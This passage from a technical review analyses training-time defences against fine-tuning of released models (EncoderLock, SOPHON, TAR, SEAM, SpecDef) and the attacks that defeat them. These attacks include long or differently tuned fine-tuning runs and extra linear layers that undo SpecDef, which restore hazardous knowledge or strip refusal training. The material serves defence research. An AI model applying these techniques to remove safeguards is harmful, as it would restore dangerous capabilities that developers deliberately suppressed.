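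The method was less effective at blocking tasks with larger photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, reached 64.8% accuracy on it. An ImageNette model pruned to block ImageWoof still reached 43.7% on ImageWoof and 81.7% on ImageNette. An ImageWoof model pruned to block ImageNette still reached 68.7% on ImageNette, while its accuracy on ImageWoof fell from 64.8% to 58.6%. Ding and colleagues also found that image encoders trained without labels kept visible target clusters after pruning, and they describe the method as sensitive to its constants.

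### Refitting an attacking head in every round

EncoderLock, which an overlapping team published in the same year, is aimed at an attacker who trains a new head on a frozen encoder. In the earlier notation, it tries to lower the ceiling $A^*(\theta)$ directly. With labelled target data, each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of the source loss $L_S$ and the target loss $L_T$ for every encoder weight, and add the 100 weights with the largest ratio $|\nabla L_T / \nabla L_S|$ to the set open to change. These weights matter to the target and comparatively little to the source.
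2. Adjust only the weights in that set to lower $L_S + \log(1 + \alpha L_S / L_T)$, with $\alpha = 1{,}000$.
3. Discard the attacking head, start a new one from random weights and train it on the target.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy on target images kept out of its training. Stop if it is below the chosen goal, and otherwise begin another round, up to a limit of 100.

The loss in step 2 cannot fall below zero, so it needs no cap. It also pushes the target loss $L_T$ up less strongly as $L_T$ rises. With a source loss of 0.01, its slope with respect to $L_T$ is about −9.9 when $L_T$ is 0.1 and −0.35 when $L_T$ is 2.3, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

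Step 3 distinguishes the method from NTL. If the attacking head stayed fixed, the encoder could defeat it by rearranging features in a way that a new head would soon learn to use. Each new head exposes the remaining class information, which the next round has to remove. Ding and colleagues write this as a minimum over encoders of a maximum over heads. In practice they train one head per round, so how closely they approximate the maximum depends on how well that head is trained.

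On VGG-11, the labelled version reduced target accuracy by an average of 64% to 79% of its original value, depending on which of five digit datasets was the source. Source accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, and the method changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average. Similar domains were harder to separate. An encoder trained on MNIST digits still supported 32.0% accuracy on EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters. The method also damaged related tasks that it was not meant to block. When the source was a house-number dataset and the target was USPS, accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 12.0%.

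Ding and colleagues tested other attackers by training 16 different heads on an encoder protected against transfer from MNIST to USPS. The heads had one to four layers and up to 136 million parameters, and none exceeded 17.89% accuracy. They also increased the attacker's share of the target data from 10% to 100%, and accuracy rose slightly but stayed low.

The 16 results take only four values: 17.89%, 13.15%, 9.87% and 8.47%. These are exactly the shares of zeros (359), ones (264), twos (198) and sixes (170) among the 2,007 images in the USPS test set, so each head had apparently learned to give one answer to every image. The encoder may have mapped all the target images to practically the same point, which would protect completely against probing. Or it may have only shrunk their differences so far that ordinary training stopped before it could pick them up. Four of the heads chose a digit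 other than zero and so did worse than the best constant answer, which suggests that at least those runs stopped early. Rescaling the features before fitting a head would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Defending without labels or pictures

If the owner has target pictures but no labels, EncoderLock uses a contrastive loss. It crops, blurs or recolours each picture to make altered copies. The loss is low when two copies of the same picture have similar features and copies of different pictures do not. Training lowers this loss on the source and raises it on the target, which should make the target classes harder to tell apart. This training does not use an attacking head, so there is none to refit.

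The table compares the two versions on VGG-11. Every figure is target accuracy in per cent after the attacker has trained a new head on 10% of the target training set.

| Source and target | Unprotected | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 96.4 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | 97.7 | 11.4 | 45.0 |
| SVHN to synthetic digits | 97.0 | 15.7 | 94.0 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 90.4 | 41.4 | 75.3 |
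| Synthetic digits to USPS | 93.6 | 18.7 | 86.8 |

In the third row, a default head lost only three points, which contradicts Ding and colleagues' argument that the unlabelled version is robust to any head because it acts on the features themselves. The contrastive loss penalizes differences between individual pictures, but a picture can become hard to tell from its neighbours while the classes stay separate. Ding and colleagues did notice small class clusters surviving in the target features.

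An owner who has only a description, such as "military vehicles", must first produce pictures. GPT-4 writes ten prompts, and an image generator uses them to make 1,000 pictures. A separate vision encoder measures how similar the pictures from different prompts are, and GPT-4 rewrites prompts whose pictures are too similar. In one case, the pictures of an antique cannon and a futuristic tank were too similar because both had a barrel. The unlabelled method then treats the synthetic pictures as the target.

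In the military-vehicle test, the attacker reached 60.6% accuracy with the unprotected ResNet-18 encoder, 11.5% against the labelled defence and 18.3% against the unlabelled defence. Against the description-only defence, the attacker reached 23.7% with rewritten prompts, 38.6% with GPT-4's first prompts and 41.8% with prompts written by hand. Picture quality mattered about as much as the prompts. Running the generator for 5 iterations per image instead of 50 raised the attacker's accuracy from 23.7% to 46.3%. On the much larger vision transformer from Facebook, the attacker's accuracy was 21.6% with labels, 18.2% without them and 29.3% with only a description, so labels did not help block the target there.

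### The from-scratch criterion for EncoderLock

Ding and colleagues tested the labelled version on VGG-11 with three pairs of digit datasets. Their security criterion was that probing should do no better than training from scratch. The protected encoders met this criterion, but the original encoders did not.

In this test, the person starting from scratch trains a whole network, while the person with the encoder trains only a head. That comparison is fair for a customer who receives only feature vectors, but wrong for someone who holds the weights and can fine-tune the network itself. On average, protection leaves more than 99.9% of the weights unchanged, so fine-tuning from them would probably beat starting from random weights by a wide margin. The published tests don't include this case.

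The assumption that the attacker has 10% of the data also affects the verdict, because a protected encoder passes more easily as the data grow. Extra labels help someone training from scratch more than someone using an encoder that limits accuracy. Small samples are the harder test, because a network trained from scratch on a few dozen images is also poor. Any class information left in the encoder could then be useful, particularly for pairs such as synthetic digits to SVHN, where probing still reached 41.4%. The tests started at 10%, so they give little evidence about an attacker with few labels. The area score from the pruning work is closer to what the criterion requires, because it covers a range of sample sizes and lets the attacker train all the weights.

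### Simulated attacks on a vision model

SOPHON extends the use of a simulated attacker from the head to the whole network. Deng and colleagues want a starting point $\theta$ from which fine-tuning on the target goes badly. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so their method runs the attack on a copy of the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original.

In each round, the defender copies the current weights and draws an attack at random. The learning rate ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and the batch size from 50 to 250, and the copy either keeps its last layer or gets a new one. The copy then takes $K = 50$ steps of fine-tuning on target data with Adam, a standard optimizer. After every step, the defender measures a loss on a different batch of target data. With $\theta_k^{(i)}$ for the weights after step $k$ of attack $i$, the quantity to lower is

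$$L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\, L_\alpha\big(\theta_k^{(i)}\big),$$

where the $\gamma_{i,k}$ are weights. One step on this loss alternates with one ordinary step on source data, for 800 rounds.

The loss $L_\alpha$ must be low when the attacked copy performs badly. Reversing the usual loss is unstable because its gradient on the correct class's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability given to that class, so the gradient grows as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues instead use $-\log(1 - p)$, whose gradient has size $p$ and vanishes once the model has stopped predicting the correct class. An alternative loss pushes the predictions towards equal probability for every class. It needs no labels and suppresses every task on the target images, whereas the labelled loss could block racial classification of faces while leaving other face tasks alone.

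The main experiment protected a CAFormer, a 54-million-parameter vision network trained on ImageNette. The target was CIFAR-10, and the defender and the attacker each received half of its training images. The attacker could train for 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy. The table shows target accuracy in per cent for three attacks.

| Starting model | All weights, old head | New head only | All weights, new head |
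|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Protection lowered source accuracy from 99.6% to 96.2%. NTL did not resist fine-tuning here, and a new head did better on the NTL network than on the unprotected one. SOPHON gave similar results on four other target datasets and four other architectures, where target accuracy reached at most 19.6%. After 20 epochs of training on faces, a protected diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. But the protected model's error had started at 0.990 and was still falling when the test ended.

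### Simulated attacks on a language model

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies a similar loop to large language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with an ordinary safeguard that makes the model fail on hazardous knowledge, then train it to survive fine-tuning. The objective is

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

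The first term is a loss on hazardous text after a simulated attack of 64 steps. The second keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and keeps its internal features close to what they were before this stage. For hazardous knowledge, training lasted 750 rounds.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the loss huge in the first few simulated steps but low afterwards, so the attacker recovered quickly. They instead reward high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words. Entropy has a maximum, so a very high value at one step cannot make up for failure at another, and the simulated attacker eventually did badly throughout.

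Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. In the conference version of their paper, they report accuracy before and after attack, averaged over 26 kinds of fine-tuning with different data, optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give accuracy on general knowledge questions outside the blocked subject.

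| Blocked subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

A model treated with RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge, scored 31.2% on biosecurity before the same attacks and 64.9% after them. TAR's average recovery fraction for that subject is only 0.17. TAR lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 points, about 30% of the undefended model's margin over guessing. The evaluation has no from-scratch baseline because the threat model excludes attackers who could pay for a significant fraction of the original training.

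An average over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one that works. The 2024 version reports that TAR did not withstand two of the 28 attacks, both of which trained a small number of added or selected parameters instead of the whole network. TAR's average biosecurity score after attack was 31.3%. That average would result if two attacks restored the full 70.5% and the other 26 left the model at 28.3%.

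TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. In the 2024 tests, a model with ordinary refusal training answered 72.5% of harmful requests on average across five fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, it answered 63.9%, and its conversation-quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Attacks that outlast the simulation

Both methods evaluate a starting point by what happens in the first 50 or 64 steps. Neither objective includes the loss at later steps, so training does not directly keep that loss high.

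Suppose the defence displaces a linear head's weights along a direction in which $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, so that each step removes 1% of the remaining displacement. After 64 steps, 53% of the displacement remains, and the defence looks fairly successful in the simulation. After 1,000 steps, only 0.004% remains. An attacker with ten times the learning rate reduces the displacement to 0.1% within the original 64 steps. Sampling more learning rates during training accounts for the higher learning rate but not for the longer run.

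Longer simulations are expensive. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps already amount to 48,000 attack steps for each attack sampled per round, not counting shortcuts, and simulating 5,000 steps each time would take 3.75 million. They also strain the approximation that makes the method affordable. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the exact effect of the released weights $\theta_0$ on the loss after $K$ steps is

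$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L(\theta_K),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $k$. SOPHON and TAR leave out the whole product and apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original. In the example above, the omitted factor is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. The approximate gradient therefore tells the defender to keep changing $\theta_0$ in a direction where the change has almost no lasting effect.

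The exact formula also implies that more simulation cannot make every defence work. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a long enough attack reaches the same result from any starting point. To resist indefinitely long attacks in practice, a defence needs either directions in which the attack progresses extremely slowly or a local optimum that the attacker's optimizer cannot leave. Deng and colleagues say they aim for the latter.

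Longer tests by Deng and colleagues show that an attacker can escape the defence. The low scores in their main experiment came from an optimizer with momentum, which barely moved the protected network from 10%. Three other optimizers, which adapt the step size for each weight, were already making progress after 20 epochs. After another 30 epochs, Adadelta reached 78.8%, Adam 75.6% and Adagrad 49.8%. Adagrad's standard deviation was 32 points, so some of its runs escaped and others probably did not.

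Adadelta's result is a recovery fraction of 0.92, measured against the unprotected network's 84.8%. The Adadelta and Adam attacks also finished 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, but took roughly ten times as many epochs by the researchers' count. SOPHON therefore slowed the attacks substantially but did not remove the advantage of having the model. The simulation used Adam, so an unfamiliar optimizer cannot explain the Adam attack's success. That attack lasted 12,500 steps, compared with 50 in the simulation. SOPHON was also vulnerable to fine-tuning in the later, independent NTLBench tests.

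In some attacks, TAR's resistance did last for more steps than it had simulated. In one run of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never dropped below 7, while the protection from an earlier method, LLMU, failed in fewer than 20. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that simulating more steps made this plateau longer and higher. Longer simulations therefore appear useful to a defender who can estimate how many steps an attacker will run, but the result does not guarantee protection after the plateau ends.

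The 2024 version of the TAR paper said in its abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and some of its attacks ran for 5,000 steps. The 2025 version says "hundreds of steps" and gives 500 as an example of a reasonable limit. The attacks in the 2025 version were nevertheless stronger on average. RMU's biosecurity score after attack rose from 57.7% to 64.9%, and TAR's rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. Step counts alone are therefore a poor guide to the strength of an attack. The learning-rate sweep by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later confirmed this by breaking TAR in about a hundred steps.

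### Coupling harmful training to general ability

SEAM, a defence for language models from 2025, accepts that the attacker will train the model and tries to make the result useless. Let $g_H$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_G$ the gradient on general data. A small harmful training step changes the general loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_G \approx -\eta\, g_G \cdot g_H = -\eta\, \lVert g_G \rVert\, \lVert g_H \rVert \cos\phi,$$

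where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, learning the harmful task also improves general ability. If they are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on it. If they point in opposite directions, every step towards the harmful task makes the model worse at everything else. The defender therefore trains the model to bring $\cos\phi$ close to −1, while other terms in the loss preserve its ordinary performance.

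The damage an attack causes depends on the size of the general gradient as well as the angle. A well-trained model has a small gradient on general data, because little is left to improve. If $\lVert g_H \rVert = 1$, $\lVert g_G \rVert = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the general loss by only 0.001, even with the gradients exactly opposed. For serious damage, the general gradient must grow as the weights move, and the directions must stay opposed along the way. The defender sets both at the released weights but can't control them after that, so coupling, like simulation, may not hold up against a long attack. An attacker who also trains for general ability would follow a different path from the one the formula describes.

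Coupling works better for language models than for narrow classifiers. A chatbot has to reason and write to help plan an attack, so it is no use to the attacker if its general ability collapses. But an attacker who only needs to classify military vehicles can still use a network that has forgotten civilian ones.

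## Slowing the retraining of a whole network, and the limit on doing so

When an attacker trains every layer, the features change at each step and the curvature changes with them, so the exact step counts for a linear head no longer apply. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues develop a theory for this case and use it to build a defence called SpecDef. They also prove that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef and similar defences with moderate resources.

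### Two step counts

The theory starts from two standard results about how long training takes. Both depend on a curvature constant $\Lambda$, which Rosati and colleagues call $L$, a symbol already used here for the loss. Moving the weights a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\Lambda d$, and $\Lambda$ is at least the largest singular value of the Hessian. The results also depend on $D$, the distance from the released weights to a point where training would converge, and $\varepsilon$, the precision the attacker wants.

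For gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\Lambda$, the number of steps until the gradient is no longer than $\varepsilon$ is given as

$$t \ge \frac{\Lambda^2 D^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The other result concerns Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum. If the loss is convex, the number of steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss is given as

$$t \ge \sqrt{\frac{2 \Lambda D^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1.$$

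A hundredfold increase in $\Lambda$ multiplies the first count by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

Like the classical bound behind condition-number immunization, each formula gives a number of steps that is enough, though the inequality signs make both counts look like minimums. The proofs only show that the gradient or the remaining loss is below a certain value after $t$ steps, then solve for $t$. For a single weight $w$ with loss $50w^2$, starting at $w = 1$ (so $\Lambda = 100$ and $D = 1$), the first formula gives a million steps for a gradient of 0.1, and the second gives 141 steps for a loss of 0.01, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step.

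Nesterov's method is optimal in the sense that, for some badly behaved losses, every gradient-based method needs about as many steps. Rosati and colleagues do not show that a defended network's loss is one of them.

The first count also overstates the effect of curvature when a defence does not change the model's outputs. An intermediate step in its proof gives a tighter figure, $2\Lambda\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the loss can fall. Such a defence does not change $\Delta$, so a hundredfold increase in $\Lambda$ multiplies this figure by 100, rather than by 10,000 as in the first count.

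As with a linear head, a real delay needs both a steep direction that limits the learning rate and a task that lies in flatter directions.

### How large singular values make the loss steeper

The effect appears even in a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the output $abx$. Let $x = 1$ and let the loss be $\tfrac12(ab - y)^2$, so that the curvature along $a$ is $b^2$. With $a = b = 1$, the output and the curvature are both 1. With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1{,}000$, the output is still 1, but the curvature is a million, because the network multiplies any change in $a$ by 1,000.

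In a real network, each layer has a matrix of weights instead of a single one. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. The Hessian contains a block of second derivatives for each pair of layers, and in many of these blocks some weight matrix $W$ appears as a factor between two others, $A$ and $C$. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the Hessian is then at least

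$$\sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of a matrix and $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest. $A$ and $C$ depend on the inputs, the activations and sometimes other weights. The cosines measure how well the directions that $W$ stretches most line up with those that $A$ and $C$ pass on. If they do not line up at all, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

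The researchers tested tiny random networks with four units per layer, raising the largest singular value of one matrix from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. The largest singular value of the Hessian rose from 1.5 to 7.8, 75 and 580 on average, and the bound was roughly half of that at the higher settings. In another check, small networks took more steps to train as the singular values grew. However, the researchers set the learning rate in that check to a tenth of the inverse curvature, so part of the slowdown came from that choice.

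### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

SpecDef applies this idea once, before release. It selects a few weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, typically between 1,000 and a million. After each matrix, it inserts an extra linear layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the two layers together compute what the original layer did. The usual setting for language models changes the top 25 singular values in five matrices. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on standard language benchmarks changed by at most one point. Changing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

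The published proof that SpecDef raises curvature contains a small error. It uses the second derivatives for the first and last layers of a small network, where the enlarged matrix and the compensating layer multiply together and cancel. The numerical check instead uses the first layer and the compensating layer, where the two matrices do not cancel and the curvature does grow.

High curvature alone need not slow the attacker. Suppose the attacker wants the network with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1{,}000$ to output 2. One gradient step with a learning rate of one millionth achieves this by changing $a$ to 0.002. The rescaling that raised the curvature a millionfold also cut the distance to the nearest solution from 0.59 to 0.001. As a result, the product $\Lambda D^2$ in Nesterov's formula, taken at the starting point, rose only from 0.34 to 1.

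SpecDef protects a model mainly by limiting the learning rates an attacker can use. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at rates below about $10^{-6}$, where updates are too small to have a numerical effect. The defender chooses $\alpha$ so that any higher rate makes training diverge, which leaves the attacker with no usable rate.

That argument depends on how firm the lower limit is. In the main language-model tests, retraining at rates below $10^{-6}$ never succeeded within 510 steps, but that is a short run for an attacker with a large budget. Some of those rates might work over many thousands of steps.

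SpecDef also blocks training on all data, including data from the source domain, so customers could not adapt the model for permitted uses either. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could tie the enlarged singular values to particular data.

### Results on image generation

The vision experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model with 860 million parameters. In one experiment, an earlier method had suppressed nudity in the model, and the attacker tried to restore it by training a small set of added weights on 50 images for 50 epochs, or 2,500 steps. A detector then counted instances of nudity in 200 generated images. The count was 346 for the original model, 59 after suppression and 311 after the attack. With IMMA, an earlier defence for image generators, the count after the attack was 128.

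SpecDef's results depended strongly on its settings. The table gives the average count after the attack over three random seeds.

| Weight matrices changed | $\alpha = 100$ | $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | $\alpha = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 408 | 313 |
| 5 | 420 | 230 | 271 |
| 25 | 332 | 138 | 0 |
| All 48 | 335 | 0 | 0 |

The defence gave no protection with one matrix changed or with the smallest multiplier. In these cases, the average count was always above the undefended model's 311. The runs varied too widely to prove that a weak setting makes the attack more effective, but a defender has little reason to use one.

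The zeros probably mean that the model stopped working. The suppressed model still produced 59 detections before the attack, so an attack that only failed to teach it anything should have left the count near 59. In related tests on artistic style, some settings turned every image black. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence, since the attacker gets nothing useful. But the attacker still has the original file and can try again with other settings. The main comparison used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Protection reportedly also holds across a range of rates if the multiplier is large enough.

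In the style tests, the attacker used 20 images to try to restore Van Gogh's style to a model that had lost it. The style returned within ten epochs both with no further defence and with IMMA. With SpecDef on all 48 matrices and a multiplier of 10,000, it had not returned after 50 epochs. On one measure of visual similarity, the images produced under SpecDef were 44% less similar to the reference images than those from the undefended model, compared with 7% for IMMA. The method can therefore disrupt the fine-tuning of image generators, but these experiments did not test it on a classifier with separate source and target domains.

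### Optimizers that account for curvature

An optimizer that estimates the curvature can take short steps in steep directions and long ones elsewhere, so one steep direction doesn't have to slow progress in the others. If the loss had constant curvature and the optimizer knew the Hessian exactly, it could reach the minimum in one step, whatever the condition number.

Rosati and colleagues tested two optimizers that estimate curvature, Sophia and AdaHessian, and a third, Muon, that evens out the size of an update across directions. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which earlier training had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Each run stopped when the model's score on a biology test passed 60%, its error on ordinary text doubled (divergence), or it reached the step limit. The table gives the average number of steps and the final score for Muon.

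| Multiplier | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 765 steps, 29% | 765 steps, 43% | 316 steps, 61% |
| 1,000 | 335 steps, 53% | 305 steps, 54% | 140 steps, 62% |
| 10,000 | 308 steps, 50% (some diverged) | 83 steps, 48% (all diverged) | 36 steps, 41% (all diverged) |
| 100,000 | 23 steps, 40% (all diverged) | 20 steps, 37% (all diverged) | 13 steps, 33% (all diverged) |

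A multiplier of 1,000 helped the attacker. At the highest rate, it cut the average number of steps from 316 to 140, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable. With a multiplier of 100,000, every run diverged. Every run with Sophia diverged at only 1,000, and every run with AdaHessian at 10,000. Rosati and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the curvature estimates and to curvature that changes as the weights move.

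The result for Muon at 10,000 is less certain. The lowest rate in the sweep had the best average score, 50%, even though at least one of its three runs diverged, so even lower rates might have worked better.

### The cost to an informed attacker

These tests use standard optimizers on the model as released. Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems for an attacker who knows how the defence works and can change the network's structure. The theorems cover defences that slow training by raising the largest curvature without changing the outputs.

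According to the first theorem, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded in size and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify signals much. The basic proof covers networks that alternate linear layers with such functions. Extending it to attention and normalization layers requires further technical conditions.

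The second theorem limits what the attacker has to pay. If the network has $n$ layers and the largest singular value in any of them is $M$, the attacker can bring every layer down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. With $M$ at one million, doubling the number of layers lowers the largest singular value to 1,000, and tripling it lowers the value to 100. The cost therefore grows linearly with $k$. The defender has to square $M$ to force the attacker to double $k$.

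The measured overhead was small. For the results in the table, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a single layer of the unlearned Llama model. Each row gives the fewest extra layers with which the attack succeeded at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

| Multiplier | Extra layers | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| $10^5$ | 1 | 130 |
| $10^6$ | 2 | 100 |
| $10^9$ | 3 | 30 |

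Raising the multiplier from $10^5$ to $10^9$ forced the attacker to add only two more layers. Once the layers were in place, the attack took about as many steps as it did on the unprotected model.

The attacker had to enlarge the model more when SpecDef defended every layer. SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, normally loses its refusal training within ten steps. SpecDef enlarged it to 876 million parameters. To restore fast training, the attacker had to enlarge it again, by a factor of about 4 for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 for a million and 10 for ten million. This factor grows faster than the logarithm of the multiplier, probably because moderately large singular values compound when every layer has them. The largest model had 4.99 billion parameters and used 9.3 GB of memory instead of 1.63 GB. Both figures rose about 5.7 times, which fits the factor of 6 better than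 the factor of 10. The time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so the attack would take little more than a minute if it again needed ten steps.

The theorem gives an amount of effort that is enough for the attack to succeed, but an attack requiring less effort may exist. Rosati and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely in general, but they acknowledge that SpecDef's changes are not hidden and that an attacker who recognizes them can reverse them.

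### Defences outside the theorem

Rosati and colleagues conclude that "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives" is open to this attack. However, the theorems cover only changes that preserve the model's outputs and work by increasing the highest curvature, and most defences for domain-separated models do not work that way.

Condition-number immunization, for example, also flattens the slow directions of a new head's loss, and reducing the largest singular values does not steepen those directions. The paper itself lists linear regression among the cases its curvature theorem does not cover, because the Hessian there depends only on the input data. BECON's plateau relies on small gradients, which is also the opposite of SpecDef's approach. Rosati and colleagues say that defences that flatten the loss are even easier to defeat, but they base this on experiments.

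SOPHON aims for a local optimum that the attacker's optimizer cannot leave. One argument against this approach is that bad local optima seem to be rare in deep networks, finding them is computationally hard, and adding noise to training can free an optimizer from one. SOPHON's failures in longer runs are consistent with this argument, but the linear-cost theorem does not establish it.

EncoderLock and pruning change what the model computes on target data, so they do not preserve its outputs. Neither theorem shows how hard it is to retrain an encoder that has merged the target classes.

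The result also does not cover hardware checks or encryption, because they restrict who can run or change the model. Rosati and colleagues recommend pursuing both for stronger guarantees.

### Two meanings of weight distance

Both step counts also grow with $D$, so a defender could try to move the released weights far from any solution to the blocked task. Rosati and colleagues consider this ineffective. They argue that pretrained weights are usually close to good solutions for many tasks, and that methods that raise the loss on unwanted data to increase the distance have not worked.

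Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then used a range of methods to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network trained from scratch without those pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about that level. After ten more epochs of training on only the other pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones returned to nearly 100%. TAR, which the researchers adapted from language models, did not increase the resistance of any method they combined it with.

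The methods that resisted best had moved the weights furthest from those of the original network. One of them, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to all the weights and then trains on the pictures the network should keep. After one epoch of this training, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures only to 61%. When the unlearning method was fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the attack restored accuracy to 99.99% after one epoch of unlearning and to 66% after a hundred. Weight Distortion's greater resistance came with lower test accuracy after the attack, about 90% compared with about 93% for weight decay.

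Siddiqui and colleagues also measured linear mode connectivity. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned networks in different proportions and tested each mixture. The two networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high in every mixture. Vulnerable methods generally left this connection intact, while retraining from scratch broke it. But how far the weights moved predicted resistance better than connectivity did. A method designed to break the connection did so but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted less well than the methods that moved them further.

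Siddiqui and colleagues measure the distance from the unlearned network back to the original one, whereas $D$ in the other paper's step counts is the distance from the released network to a solution for the attacker's task. The original network is one such solution, so the nearest solution is no farther away than the original and can be far closer. In the two-weight example, changing $a = b = 1$ to $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1{,}000$ moves the weights a distance of 999, but the nearest weights that give an output of 2 are then only 0.001 away.

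Distance from the original weights is therefore only an indirect sign that the old solution has gone, and a defender can increase it without removing anything. It worked as a predictor for the methods in this comparison, which add noise to the weights, shrink them or push them away from the original while retraining. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this further by repeatedly blending the trained weights with random ones. The rationale is that a network's weights have a higher condition number at initialization than after training. If each round keeps 95% of the old weights, less than 1% of them remains after a hundred rounds, and the attacker is close to starting from scratch. The defender then has to retrain the source task too.

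The attacks also differ. Siddiqui and colleagues give the attacker at most some of the forgotten pictures, because relearning is trivial with all of them, so whatever returns in their experiment must have survived in the weights. An attacker on a domain-separated model has labelled target data and can learn the task anew, however far the weights have moved. The finding by Siddiqui and colleagues is therefore most useful for predicting the gain over the from-scratch baseline. It also fits the other paper's view of loss-raising methods, since one such method, NegGrad+, moved the weights little and failed to prevent relearning.

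The evidence that distance helps is still fairly narrow. On ResNet-34, the method that explicitly maximizes distance became vulnerable when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings, which they suspect were wrong for the larger network. The attacks all used the same low learning rate, and most lasted ten epochs. Accuracy for the most resistant methods hardly changed during that time, which suggests that more steps alone would not have restored much accuracy.

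### Whether stopping small budgets is worthwhile

In a public discussion of training-time domain authorization, one reader objected that the defences had been tested only against tiny attacks. A 2024 defence paper had tested one epoch on 10,000 examples, a negligible amount of training compared with building the model. The reader argued that a defence should withstand a budget of at least a million dollars if the worry is that the open-source community will remove a model's safeguards, and 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch if the attacker is a state or a large terrorist group. The reader had thought about how to defend against such well-funded attackers and saw no promising approach.

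One of the researchers behind the work agreed that the attacks had been very small and that nobody yet knew how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to break it. Such a defence would not affect groups that can train their own model, but the researcher still thought it valuable to stop everyone who cannot afford to. If future models cost billions of dollars and governments can trace computing on that scale, a defence that forces attackers to spend nearly as much as training from scratch would make their activity visible to regulators.

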